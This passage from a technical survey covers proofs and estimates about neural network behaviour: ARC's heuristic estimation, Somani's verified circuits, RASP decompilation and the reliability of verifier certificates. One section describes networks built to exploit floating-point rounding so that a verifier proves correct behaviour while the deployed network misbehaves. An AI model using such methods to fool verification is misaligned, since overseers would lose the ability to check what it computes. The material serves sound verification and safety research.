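Here K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. If K is 3 for every layer and each layer adds a new error of 0.1, the error bound is 0.1 after one layer, 4 after four layers and 328 after eight.

Part of the new error comes from features that meet at the same ReLU unit. If two features contribute 3 and −2 to a unit's input, its output is ReLU(1) = 1, whereas adding their separate outputs would give 3. At each unit, the proof keeps only the contribution of the dominant feature, the one with the largest contribution, and allows for the total size of the others. The *interaction metric* is the part of this allowance due to one other feature, weighted by how strongly the unit affects the layer's output.

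The researchers tested this on a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. With ordinary crosscoders, the dominant feature supplied an average of 30% of the total size of the contributions to a unit. Penalizing interactions during the crosscoder's training raised this share to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy, and to 80% with a 20% higher reconstruction loss. With a moderate penalty, keeping only the dominant feature at each unit of the middle layer preserved 63% of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10% without the penalty.

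The penalty changes only the description of the network, so it avoids the main objection to retraining a network to make it verifiable. But the bound is still vacuous for the whole model, and the paper claims a non-vacuous bound only within a single feedforward layer. Handling interactions better would not be enough to fix this, because in the last layer, replacing the real activations with the crosscoder's full reconstruction recovered only 13% of the performance lost by zeroing the layer.

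### Assuming independence until someone shows otherwise

ARC considers worst-case bounds the wrong tool for structureless noise, because it is often impossible to prove that something has no structure. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but treating the digits as random gives a sensible estimate. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) turn this approach into a default rule by estimating the average of a product of two quantities as the product of their averages, unless there is specific information about how the quantities vary together.

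In the exclusive-or network, h1 averages 1 and h2 averages ¼ over the four corners, so the default estimate for the average of h1·h2 is ¼. The true average is ½, because both units are largest at (1, 1). ARC uses the term *heuristic explanation* for this kind of estimate, which, unlike a proof, can be revised when someone points out a fact like this one.

The simplified maximum task from the last section lets us compare a proof, an estimate and the truth. The sequence was (3, a, b, 0), with a and b each 0, 1 or 2, and the model was right if the products of attention weight and push for a and b added up to less than 250. The weights for 0, 1 and 2 were 1, 3 and 9, and the pushes were 20, 4 and 14. If we ignore the fact that each weight belongs with a particular push, there are nine equally likely products for each position:

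4, 12, 14, 20, 36, 42, 60, 126, 180

Of the 81 ways to pick a product for a and another for b, only 4 reach 250, so the estimated accuracy is 77/81, or 95%. The true accuracy is 8/9, or 89%, and the proof guarantees 4/9, or 44%. The estimate is much closer to the true accuracy than the proof's bound is, but it is too high, and we can't tell that from the calculation alone.

Gabriel Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, applied the method to a trained transformer that reports the largest of ten different numbers from 1 to 64. He estimated the average probability that the model gives to the right answer, in four steps:

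1. Fix the largest number, say 40. Calculate from the weights how the attention scores are distributed, both for the 40 and for a randomly chosen other number.
2. Convert scores to attention weights, treating the scores of all ten numbers as independent.
3. Calculate the distribution of each logit, treating the attention that a number gets as independent of what the head copies from it.
4. Convert logits to the probability of answering 40, treating the logits as independent too. Then average over every possible maximum.

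The calculation stores each distribution as ten equally likely values and takes about three seconds. Step 3 makes the same simplification as the toy example, and it is again false because both quantities depend on the number.

For the trained model, the estimate was 99.992% and the true value was 99.990%. Wu also made 100 less accurate models by adding random noise to the weights. His estimates for these were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average, so someone relying on them would think the noisy models were better than they are. According to ARC, the estimator roughly follows the cubic proof of Gross and colleagues but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them, and it gets much closer to the true accuracy than their proofs do. The comparison is loose, because Wu used longer sequences without repeated numbers and a different score.

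### Counting surprise

A heuristic explanation has no proof length, so ARC proposes another way to measure how much it explains. *Surprise accounting* adds two quantities, both in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

One quantity counts the coincidences in the network that the explanation identifies, and another measures how unlikely the behaviour still looks given the explanation. ARC's example is a circuit of logic gates with 8 inputs that outputs "true" in all 256 cases. Its two halves read the same inputs and feed a final "or" gate.

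| What the explanation points out | Explanation | What remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
| the last gate is "or", which is true ¾ of the time on random inputs | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
| also, the "not" gates in the two halves follow a matching pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
| also, each "and" in one half corresponds to an "or" in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

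The second row leaves 256 × log₂(4/3) = 106.25 bits, because each of the 256 outputs had a probability of ¾. The third row barely improves the total but makes the fourth possible. The best explanation here is also a proof that the output is always true, because the patterns together show that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other.

If the measure's total equals the amount of selection that produced the behaviour, one shouldn't expect to find a better explanation. For a trained network, that amount is at most the number of bits in its weights. Wu did not do this accounting for his maximum-finding model, but he set the limit at roughly the model's number of parameters and strongly suspected that his explanation exceeds it. If he is right, his estimator predicts the model's performance well without meeting ARC's standard for understanding it.

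### Estimates compared with sampling

ARC has more recently studied whether an estimate made from the weights can beat running the network on random inputs. *Competing with sampling* introduces the *matching sampling principle*, the conjecture that a method that works from a network's structure can always do at least as well as sampling for the same amount of computation, if it is given a suitable explanation. An algorithm has to be able to use this explanation, which may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people.

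ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny trained networks for testing this. The most studied ones process a sequence one number at a time and output the position of the second-largest.

| Parameters | Length of sequence | Accuracy | Estimate compared with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | far more efficient |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | about equal |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | no competitive estimate |

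For the smallest network, the difference between the two logits is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, with different positive coefficients in different wedges of the plane. The network is right if this difference changes sign exactly where x₀ = x₁. In the two wedges that contain that line, the coefficients differ by about 1 part in 2¹¹, so the boundary is slightly off and the error rate is about 1 in 2π × 2¹¹, or 1 in 13,000. Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs for similar precision.

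This explanation has about 40 bits of surprise: 14 for checking the signs and sizes of weights, 4 for comparing coefficients in the other wedges, and 22 for the two near-equalities. ARC considers this a full understanding, since training probably had to select for those near-equalities.

In the 432-parameter network, ARC could describe 5 of the 16 hidden units as tracking the largest number so far, or the largest with one recent number left out. Most of the other 11 are more densely connected. Even the descriptions of the first 5 are approximate, and ARC has not bounded or estimated their errors. ARC would regard a method that matched sampling on this network as a major breakthrough.

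Estimates do much better on untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies feedforward networks with random weights and up to 256 units per layer. When a unit's input is the sum of many small, nearly independent terms, that input roughly follows a bell curve. If the curve has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the unit's average output after the ReLU can be calculated without running the network, and is 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40. The paper's algorithm tracks means and correlations through each layer, and the versions that use more compute also track departures from the bell curve.

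With the same number of arithmetic operations, the best versions had about a thousandth of sampling's mean squared error for networks with 2 hidden layers, and a tenth to a hundredth with 4. With 8 layers, the most elaborate version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count operations rather than time. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that its unoptimised programs often take longer to run than sampling.

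The advantage is greatest for rare events. Running a network 5,695 times will usually produce no cases of an event with a probability of 1 in 570,000. With a similar number of operations, Wu and colleagues estimated probabilities of that size with a relative error under 30%. To check the estimates, they had to use networks small enough to run 2³⁴ times.

Random networks are the best case for this approach because they contain little except structureless noise. Training introduces dependencies that the algorithm doesn't track, and ARC expects to need extra information about which ones matter. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared two kinds of method on small trained transformers. One kind extrapolates from activations, and the other searches for inputs likely to cause the rare output. Both did better than plain sampling, and the search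 methods did best.

### When an estimate is wrong

Suppose a system has two safeguards, and each misses 1 dangerous input in 1,000. If we assume the misses are independent, we estimate that 1 dangerous input in a million gets past both. But if the same inputs defeat both safeguards, the true rate is 1 in 1,000, a thousand times higher than the estimate. That is also the lowest upper limit we can prove from the two separate rates, and it is a thousand times too high if the misses are in fact independent.

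ARC argues that a worst-case bound like this is useless for large networks. An estimate at least gives a number that people can improve by looking for structure, and people already reason this way when they interpret a circuit and assume that no unexamined part of the network cancels its effect. Gross and colleagues partly agree, and suggest replacing worst-case bounds with typical-case estimates as one way to handle structureless noise.

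The case for proofs is that the assumption of independence can fail exactly where it matters. Researchers can check an estimate of a common event by sampling, but for rare events in a large network they may have no practical way to detect a missed correlation. Training makes this worse. ARC wants to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train it until the estimate is acceptably small, but training could also lower the estimate by producing correlations that the estimator overlooks. ARC's plan therefore requires an estimator that is robust to adversaries, and nobody has built one for trained networks of any size. A sound bound avoids this problem because the true failure rate cannot exceed it, even after the model has been trained to lower it.

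## Replacing parts of a network with checkable programs

If part of a network resists both proof and explanation, one can replace it with something simpler and verify the result. Somani, the independent researcher whose quote-closing circuits served as examples above, does this in his preprint and compares it with two less invasive routes. (He drafted the text with help from a language model, GPT-5.6 Pro, and has released the code and the record of each check.)

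The direct route encodes a circuit and its trained weights for a solver, so the proof is about those weights. The second route trains a small ReLU network, called a *surrogate*, to copy the circuit, and a solver then compares a proposed program with the surrogate. The third route, which Somani calls *verified distillation*, replaces part of an attention head with a program, so the proof covers only the altered model.

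### Four properties of a circuit

Somani's two tasks each have two possible answers. In one, the model closes a quotation with a single or a double mark, and in the other it closes a bracket with a square or a curly one. A short reference program gives the right answer. For a circuit and a finite list of inputs, he checks four properties:

| Property | What must hold | In the quote task |
|---|---|---|
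| Functional equivalence | on every input, the circuit and the reference program choose the same answer | the circuit picks the mark that opened the quotation |
| Invariance | two inputs that differ only in irrelevant ways get the same answer | changing the quoted words changes nothing |
| Edge necessity | for each connection (edge), there is an input whose answer changes if one deletes it | without the connection, some quotation gets the wrong mark |
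| Robustness | on every input, moving each entry of the last internal vector by at most ε leaves the answer the same | small disturbances just before the output do no harm |

The first two properties overlap. If the reference program uses only the opening mark, the output of a circuit that always matches it can't depend on anything else.

The direct route worked on Somani's 8,000-parameter transformer, which has 128 possible inputs per task. Its quote and bracket circuits both passed all four checks with ε = 0.01, although a retrained copy passed the robustness check only without normalisation.

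He then replaced the attention in these small circuits with programs. A *program head* selects where to read using a fixed rule about tokens and positions, such as "attend to the opening quotation mark", instead of multiplying queries by keys. It keeps the learned weights that determine what it copies from there. For the quote task, the solver needed about 113,000 logical statements per connection with normalisation, 66,000 without it and 31,000 once program heads replaced the attention.

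When Somani retrained the small model to recover its accuracy after installing a program, the model learned to do the task by a route that bypassed the program. He changed the training to penalise success while the program was ablated, but the mechanism moved to a later head. He got circuits that used the programs and passed all four checks only after he had replaced that head with a program too and penalised bypasses in both the circuit and the full model.

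### Verifying a stand-in

Somani tried the surrogate approach on circuits derived from Gao, Rajaram and colleagues' *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). For each of two tasks, quote tracking and bracket counting, he searched for a program that agreed with the circuit on a set of examples, then used a solver to check whether the program agreed with the surrogate on every input in a larger bounded domain.

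Both programs were right on every example. The solver verified the bracket program but found a three-token counterexample to the quote program: a double quotation mark between two exclamation marks. On this input, the circuit and its surrogate produced a single quotation mark, while the program produced a double one. The program's answer looks more sensible, so the solver seems to have found a mistake in the circuit that the proposed explanation left out.

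The result applies to the original circuit only if the surrogate matches it exactly. Checking this on a finite domain requires running the circuit on every input, and the program could then be compared with the circuit directly. The surrogate therefore makes searching easier but doesn't strengthen the proof.

### Preparing a GPT-2-sized model

For the larger experiment, Somani trained his own model with the dimensions of the smallest GPT-2. He replaced softmax with *sparsemax*, a piecewise linear alternative that gives many positions no attention, and used *LeakyReLU* units, which shrink negative inputs instead of setting them to zero.

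He then removed the normalisation, which divides a vector by its standard deviation. The standard deviation varies with the input, so over 5,000 further training steps he replaced it with a fixed number in all 25 places. This made the normalisation linear, so he could merge it into the neighbouring weights.

The table shows how each change affected the model's loss on web text, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the next token. The last row covers the program heads described below, and its loss is calculated from the perplexity (the exponential of the loss) that Somani reports.

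| Model | Loss | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-2 design, trained the same way | 3.1340 | |
| With sparsemax and LeakyReLU | 3.1969 | 0.0629 |
| Normalisation removed | 3.2056 | 0.0087 |
| Program heads installed and adjusted | 3.2414 | 0.0358 |

Of the three changes, removing normalisation raises the loss the least, and together they raise it by 0.107. None of these increases is large, but Somani measured general quality only by how well the model predicts text, and did not test it on a wider set of tasks.

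### Circuits that were almost exact

Somani first tried to find a small exact circuit in this model without altering its attention. In each of three rounds, he selected circuits using one set of prompts and then tested them once on new ones. Prompts from earlier rounds, including the test prompts, became part of the next search. (He had discarded a pilot after finding that its 128 prompts were 16 templates repeated eight times.)

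| Prompts used in the search | New prompts | Quote circuit right on | Bracket circuit right on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 256 | 256 | 247 |
| 512 | 256 | 256 | 255 |
| 768 | 512 | 511 | 512 |

In the first two rounds, the bracket circuits were exact on the prompts used to find them, but each failed on new ones. Before the third round, Somani changed his selection rule to favour a larger margin on a circuit's worst prompt over fewer connections. The resulting quote circuit had 17 connections and missed one prompt. The bracket circuit was right on all 512 prompts, but it had 340 connections and kept all 144 of the model's attention heads, so the search had localised almost nothing. Its score shows, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate on similar prompts is below about 0.6%.

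An average would have hidden these failures, since 255 out of 256 is 99.6%, and most circuit studies would count that as a success.

Both tasks need the same algorithm, finding the opening mark and copying its type, so Somani attributes the difference between them to how the trained model spreads each behaviour over its parts. That is plausible, but he tested one model with one family of search methods, and a better search might still find a small exact circuit for brackets.

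### The lesion audit

Somani then set out to build a circuit he could verify, again for the quote task. He started from a circuit with two attention heads, 7.11 and 9.0 (the first number is the layer). He searched for a program to replace each head's attention pattern and, as before, retrained the whole model to use the programs. In two runs of 10,000 steps, the model still got some prompts wrong. A corrected version got every prompt right, but he could then delete both programs without changing any of the model's answers.

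To find out whether retraining had created this bypass, he zeroed the two heads in the normalisation-free model as it was before he installed any programs. The model still chose the right mark on 1,256 of 1,280 prompts, or 98.1%, so the bypass already existed and retraining had only extended it to the other 24 prompts. The problem of backup components therefore also arises in a model of realistic size. When he zeroed the whole circuit, the model got only 710 prompts right, little better than the 640 it would get by always giving the same answer. This suggests that the backup route shares some of the circuit's other parts.

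He then froze every weight outside the program heads, recorded a cryptographic fingerprint of the frozen weights, and adjusted only the numbers through which the program heads write their results. These numbers have no effect when the heads are set to zero, so with the heads removed the model must behave exactly as it did before the adjustment, and it still gets 1,256 prompts right. The adjustment therefore cannot have created a new bypass, whatever data he used, but the old bypass remains.

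With the programs installed and nothing retrained, the model made 23 errors. Tuning two numbers, one for the strength of each head's output, removed them all. Somani kept a version in which he had tuned more of the heads' weights, because it predicted ordinary text slightly better.

### The three-connection circuit

A new search on the adjusted model dropped head 9.0 and left a chain:

embedding → first feedforward layer → program head 7.11 → logits

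The feedforward layer identifies the kind of mark each token is, and the program head copies this from the opening mark to the end of the text. Somani verified the chain on all 1,280 prompts from the last round (768 search prompts and 512 test prompts), so the verification used no new prompts. Half of the prompts need a single mark and half need a double one.

To check equivalence and invariance, he computed the two logits for every prompt as exact fractions and compared them. For edge necessity, he found that deleting any of the three connections gave the wrong answer on 640 prompts. This result is almost inevitable for a chain, because cutting it anywhere stops information about the opening mark from reaching the output. The remaining circuit then gives the same answer every time, which is right for half of the prompts. Testing edge necessity would be more informative for a circuit with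 parallel branches.

#### How much disturbance the answer survives

Of the four properties, only robustness covers infinitely many cases. If the network has no final normalisation, each logit is a weighted sum of the entries of the last internal vector, plus a constant, so the largest safe disturbance has a simple formula.

Suppose the vector has three entries, (1, 0.2, 0.7), and the constants are zero. The output weights are (2, −1, 0.5) for the single mark and (1, 1, 0.5) for the double mark. The logits are then 2.15 and 1.55, so the single mark leads by 0.6. The two sets of weights differ by 1, −2 and 0. If each entry can move by up to ε, the most harmful change lowers the first entry by ε and raises the second by ε, which reduces the lead by ε + 2ε = 3ε. The single mark therefore stays ahead as long as 3ε is less than 0.6, that is, for any ε below 0.2. In general:

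radius = (lead of the right answer) / (sum of the absolute differences between the two answers' output weights)

The denominator is the *L1 norm* of the difference. The formula is exact, since at the radius itself the worst disturbance produces a tie.

In Somani's circuit, the vector has 768 entries. The radius ranges from 0.01515 to 0.0364 across the prompts, with a median of 0.0226. All of the prompts pass at the ε of 0.01 he had fixed in advance, although a disturbance of that size could reduce the lead by two-thirds on the prompt with the smallest radius.

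For comparison, the entries of this vector in the full model have a standard deviation of around 0.3. The parts of the network that the circuit omits probably contribute far more than 0.01 to many of them, so the robustness proof doesn't show that the circuit's answer would stay the same with those parts restored. Somani checked this by running the full altered model, which was right on all 1,280 prompts.

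All the checks together took 66.6 seconds. An earlier encoding, which left every intermediate value for the solver to work out, took about 494 seconds to build for a single prompt, so 1,280 prompts would have taken about a week. For a given prompt, the program head's choice of positions is fixed, and the faster method calculates in advance which side of zero each LeakyReLU unit is on. The solver then only has to do arithmetic, without any search.

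#### What is proved, and about which model

The four proofs show that a circuit in the altered model is enough to choose between two quotation marks on 1,280 listed prompts. They do not show that the altered model relies on this circuit, and the audit found that the model could do the task without either program head on 98% of the prompts.

Somani does not claim that the original head follows the program, that the original model contains a three-connection circuit, or that the altered model answers other prompts correctly. He also makes no claim about brackets at this scale, because he hasn't yet built a program head for them. The circuit resembles one that Gao and colleagues found in a different model, which makes it more believable that transformers solve the task this way, but he presents the resemblance only as a structural comparison.

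The experiment is most useful for showing that one can put a small verified part into a working language model with a modest loss in quality, and for carefully recording how often looser methods were inadequate. It provides less evidence about what trained models do by themselves.

### Programs for ordinary attention heads

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, replaced far more heads than Somani did, but used looser standards for accepting a program. For each head in four models, they summarised its attention weights on simple stories and asked a language model to write a Python function that predicts those weights from the text. This produced 1,664 programs for about $150.

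The researchers scored each program by its overlap with the head's actual attention weights, which is the sum of the smaller of each pair of weights divided by the sum of the larger. If a head gives two positions weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the program gives them 1 and 0, the overlap is 0.7/1.3, or 54%. With the best available program for each head, the overlap averaged 79% for Llama-3B, which has three billion parameters. For GPT-2, the average is 69% in the paper's main text and 61% in an appendix. For 96% of GPT-2's heads, the best program was written for a different head, so many of these programs describe common patterns, such as attending mostly to the first token, rather than what is particular to one head.

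Replacing the quarter of the heads that the programs matched best raised perplexity by as little as 16%. This could mean that those heads matter little, so Hayes and colleagues also tried deleting them. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, deletion always did more harm than replacement. In the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, there was no difference until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or deleted. On question-answering tests, replacing heads in GPT-2 was hardly better than deleting them until roughly half had been replaced or deleted. The programs capture something that the models use, but less than one might infer from the number of heads they can replace.

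Nothing here is a proof. The programs only approximate the attention weights, and the comparisons all use sampled text.

### Turning a whole transformer into a program

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) start from an exact translation of a transformer into RASP, the family of programming languages that includes the B-RASP that Lu and colleagues used for binary increment. Huang and colleagues define a version of RASP in which one operation scores pairs of positions, another averages values using those scores, and a third transforms the values at each position.

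They prove that any transformer of GPT-2's general design has an equivalent program in this language, provided its normalisation steps are exactly linear. The program needs a separate variable for every path through the network, so its length grows exponentially with the number of layers. When the task is to find the most frequent letter in a string, the program for a model with one layer of four heads has 56 lines, and the program for a model with four such layers has 16,201,616.

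The researchers then prune the program and replace its learned tables with simple standard ones where they can. For both models, this yields the same three-line program. It averages over the string to get each letter's share and uses the shares as logits, so for "abac" the letter a has the highest logit, ½.

The proof of equivalence no longer holds after pruning. Huang and colleagues accept a short program if, on at least 90% of random test inputs, it makes the same prediction as the model at every position that counts. The program they prove equivalent is millions of lines long, while the short one that people can read has only been tested. The proof also has a gap, because the normalisation in their models is only approximately linear.

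The results depend on whether a model can handle longer inputs than it saw in training. Huang and colleagues trained on strings of fewer than 50 symbols and tested on up to 150. At least one model passed this test on eight algorithmic tasks and 14 formal languages, and the method worked on all eight tasks and nine of the languages. It failed on the three tasks and three languages where no model passed. They take these failures as evidence that such models contain no short program, which fits earlier theory. But the method also failed on the other five languages, which models had learned properly. For nested brackets, it recovered programs at maximum depths of 2, 4 and 12 but not 3, where it couldn't make the normalisation linear. The failure at depth 3 looks more like a limit of the method than a property of that depth.

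#### Proofs about the programs

One can prove properties of a program for inputs of any length, which none of the finite lists above allow. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) does this for C-RASP, a related language that works by counting. To recognise balanced brackets, for example, a C-RASP program counts the opening and closing brackets up to each position, and accepts a string if the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones and the totals are equal at the end.

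Jiang and colleagues translate such programs into Lustre, a language for embedded control systems that has strong automatic checkers. A checker can then prove that two programs accept exactly the same strings, or that one accepts every string the other does. The general problem is undecidable, so no method can settle every case, but on their benchmarks, learning a program and verifying it took at most 300 seconds in total.

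They learn these programs by random search from examples of right and wrong strings, without using a trained network. The two lines of work could in principle be joined, because Huang and colleagues prove that a restricted form of their language, with rounded numbers, is equivalent to C-RASP. One could then decompile a transformer and prove that the resulting program is correct on strings of every length. The proof would still apply only to the program, and the evidence that the transformer does the same thing would be that the two agree on a sample of strings up to 150 symbols long.

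### Training networks with few weights

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI changed the training to make the network easier to read. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each weight matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks with two possible answers each. To find a circuit, they searched for the smallest set of units and channels that could do a task while everything else was held at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of equal quality.

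The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first feedforward layer, one unit responds to any quotation mark, while another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value. The four components involved have only 41 connections to the whole network, so a person can look at everything they do.

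A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One head averages an "opening bracket" signal over the preceding text, and another compares the average with a threshold. Gao and colleagues saw that this could go wrong. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and the model closes two lists. Among 20 tokens the same two brackets give 0.1, and it closes only one. The full model did fail on long nested lists, and a stray opening bracket in a comment fooled it in the other direction. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on long lists. (The depth-4 program that Huang and colleagues recovered avoids the problem, because it compares bracket frequencies with the frequency of the start marker, which appears once and is diluted at the same rate.)

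Predicting new failures is better evidence than a high faithfulness score, but it is not proof. Gao and colleagues use ablation to test whether their circuits are sufficient and necessary, and say that full confidence would require something like causal scrubbing. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, which replicates their main results, presents evidence that the pruned circuits do not match what the models compute. Somani's audit also showed that a small circuit can do the task without being the one the model uses.

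Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect the method to reach the most capable models. As an alternative, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps between the activations of the two. When they changed the quote-type signal in the sparse model and mapped that change onto the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other quotation mark. The sparse model stands in for the ordinary one, much like Somani's surrogate, but the link between the two models rests on experiments instead of an exhaustive check.

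*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights in sparse models can be explained individually, unlike in ordinary models. This evidence is also empirical. If weights can be explained separately, a proof would have fewer interactions to bound. However, the circuits of Gao and colleagues still contain attention scores that multiply queries by keys, the operation that Somani had to replace before he could verify anything at this scale.

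## Checking the certificate itself

When a verifier reports that a property is false, it also returns a counterexample, and anyone can run the network on that input to see the violation. When it reports that a property is true, there is usually nothing to run. Someone who accepts that report as a fact about a working network has to trust five things:

| What one trusts | How it can fail | A check |
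|---|---|---|
| The verified file holds the network that runs | the export omits a branch or adds a bias along the wrong axis | run both on the same inputs and compare the outputs |
| The verifier's model of each operation | the code handles only one setting of a layer | see whether activations from real runs stay inside the verifier's bounds |
| The arithmetic | the running network rounds differently from the verifier | compare the proven margin with the largest possible rounding error |
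| The solver | a bug produces a false "proved" | try it on questions with known answers, or check its certificate with another program |
| The stated property | swapped limits leave the domain empty | find one input in the domain, then try a property that should fail |

### The exported file

Most verifiers read a file exported from the program that defines the network. George and colleagues describe several ways the file can differ from the program. Some exporters run the program once and record the operations it performs, so the file omits any branch that this run did not take. The meaning of an operation can depend on the version of the file format. Padding, attention masks and the order of a table's axes can also change during export.

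Suppose a network scores two images at once, gives both the logits (0, 0.5), and then adds a bias of 1 to the first class. Both images should end up with (1, 0.5), so the first class wins. If the exported version adds the bias to the first image instead of the first class, the images get (1, 1.5) and (0, 0.5), and the second class wins both times. The table of logits is 2 × 2 either way, so the program reports no error. A proof about the exported file could therefore be valid and still be about the wrong network.

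Comparing outputs on a few hundred inputs should catch most mistakes of this kind. A cryptographic fingerprint, like the one Somani recorded for his frozen weights, shows whether the file has changed since.

The file that states the property has a similar weakness. According to Ladner and colleagues, the older version of the competition's format had no well-defined syntax, so each team wrote its own parser, and these parsers differed subtly. The 2026 competition introduced a version with a formal grammar.

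### Adding the same numbers in a different order

Because computers round each result to a fixed number of binary digits, a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a unit answers "yes" when 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 add up to more than 0.6. In standard double precision:

| Order | Result | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 | 0.6000000000000001 | yes |
| 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) | 0.6 | no |

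The computer stores none of these four numbers exactly. The exact sum of the three stored numbers exceeds the stored threshold by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷, so a proof in exact arithmetic would correctly establish that the answer is "yes". A machine that adds 0.2 and 0.3 first still outputs "no". Graphics processors split long sums into parts that run in parallel, and they can combine the parts in a different order from one run to the next.

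Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is *theoretically sound* if its bounds hold for the network in exact arithmetic, and *practically sound* if they hold for every result the running network could produce. They prove that a theoretically sound verifier need not be practically sound.

The usual protection against rounding is *directed rounding*, which rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up. The interval then always contains the exact result, but it can still miss the result that a machine produces. Single precision cannot store 16,777,217, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again:

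(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

If a verifier subtracts first, it does no rounding, so its interval runs from 1 to 1 and excludes the 0 that another machine computes. If it adds first, its interval runs from 0 to 2 and covers both results. Szász and colleagues show that interval arithmetic bounds the running network's result if the orders that give the smallest and largest values are known. Those orders are hard to find, because even ten numbers can be added in more than 34 million ways.

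Exact rational arithmetic has the same limitation. A verifier can convert the weights to fractions without error, as Somani did, because every finite floating-point number is a whole number times a power of two. The verifier then never has to round, but it would still prove that the sum above is 1.

Rounding error is less likely to change a network's answer when that answer leads by a wide margin. A standard result in numerical analysis bounds the rounding error of a sum, whatever order its terms are added in. In single precision, a logit that adds 768 products whose absolute values total 100 can be wrong by at most about 0.005. If the right answer provably leads by 0.1, rounding in this last step cannot reverse it. The proof must also account for errors from earlier layers, and worst-case bounds on those errors grow quickly with depth. Szász and colleagues know of no verifier that is practically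 sound on machines where the order of addition varies at random. They mention fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative, because it represents numbers as multiples of one small unit and its rounding error is easier to bound.

### Networks built to exploit rounding

Attackers can make rounding errors much larger than they would be by accident. Jia and Rinard used numerical error to find counterexamples to robustness claims that a verifier had proved. According to Szász and colleagues, this attack works only if the verifier and the running network use different precision. Zombori and colleagues (2021) instead exploited rounding inside a mixed-integer solver, but that method does not affect verifiers that only propagate bounds.

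Szász and colleagues hide a detector in the network itself. A toy version adds one term to the exclusive-or network:

d = 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216

output = y + 10·(1 − d)

In exact arithmetic, d is 1 and the extra term vanishes, so a verifier can prove that the network computes exclusive-or. On a single-precision machine that adds from left to right, d is 0 and the output is y + 10, so the network classifies every input as 1. Because this failure depends on the machine, testing every input on a different kind of machine would not reveal it.

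Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or the precision of the operations, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable. Someone who reads every weight of a compact network would probably notice a weight of 16 million, although an attacker could try to disguise the detector. Searching for counterexamples on the machine that will run the network is a more direct check, and it also catches mistakes made when exporting it.

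### Verifiers with bugs

Even if a method is sound on paper, the program that implements it can be wrong. The annual competition detects false proofs mostly by checking whether another tool has found a counterexample to the same property. If nobody has found one, the proof counts as correct.

SobolBox, one of the 2026 entries, shows how much this can miss. It samples inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs, and reports "proved" if the range of outputs it has found contains no violation. Its developer describes these answers as unsound. On the aircraft networks, it still received credit for 115 proofs and no penalties. On a benchmark of image-generating networks, it received credit for nine proofs, more than any other tool, and was penalized on two other questions.

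Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, remove the need for comparison by training small networks with known counterexamples:

1. Choose an input and a second point near the edge of the allowed region around it.
2. Train the network to misclassify the second point by a small margin, and to classify correctly any other nearby point that an attack finds.
3. Attack the finished network with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each, and with a second collection of attacks. Discard the planted point if any attack finds a counterexample.

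This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. In the two networks where Zhou and colleagues measured the distance, the counterexamples were on average less than 0.001 from an input that the network gets right, which helps to explain why attacks miss them. Any claim to have proved a property that one of these counterexamples violates must be false.

The counts below follow from the percentages that Zhou and colleagues report. Marabou is a successor to Reluplex.

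| Verifier | False proofs | Networks affected |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 10 when splitting on units, 7 when splitting inputs | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT | 10 when splitting on units, 4 when splitting inputs | average pooling |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | tanh units and vision transformers |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | |
| PyRAT | 0 | |

(The last two could not read the vision transformers.)

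α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same networks because they share a library, auto_LiRPA. An average-pooling layer replaces each small window of numbers with its average, and the library assumed that the window always moves by its own width. If it moved by a different amount, the library silently returned wrong bounds. Agreement between these two tools would therefore have been poor evidence that either was right. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. The cause of Marabou's false proofs remains unknown, though its developers suspect the connection to an outside solver, Gurobi. Marabou had also reported proofs for an entire vision-transformer benchmark in the 2023 competition, and those results later turned out to be unsound.

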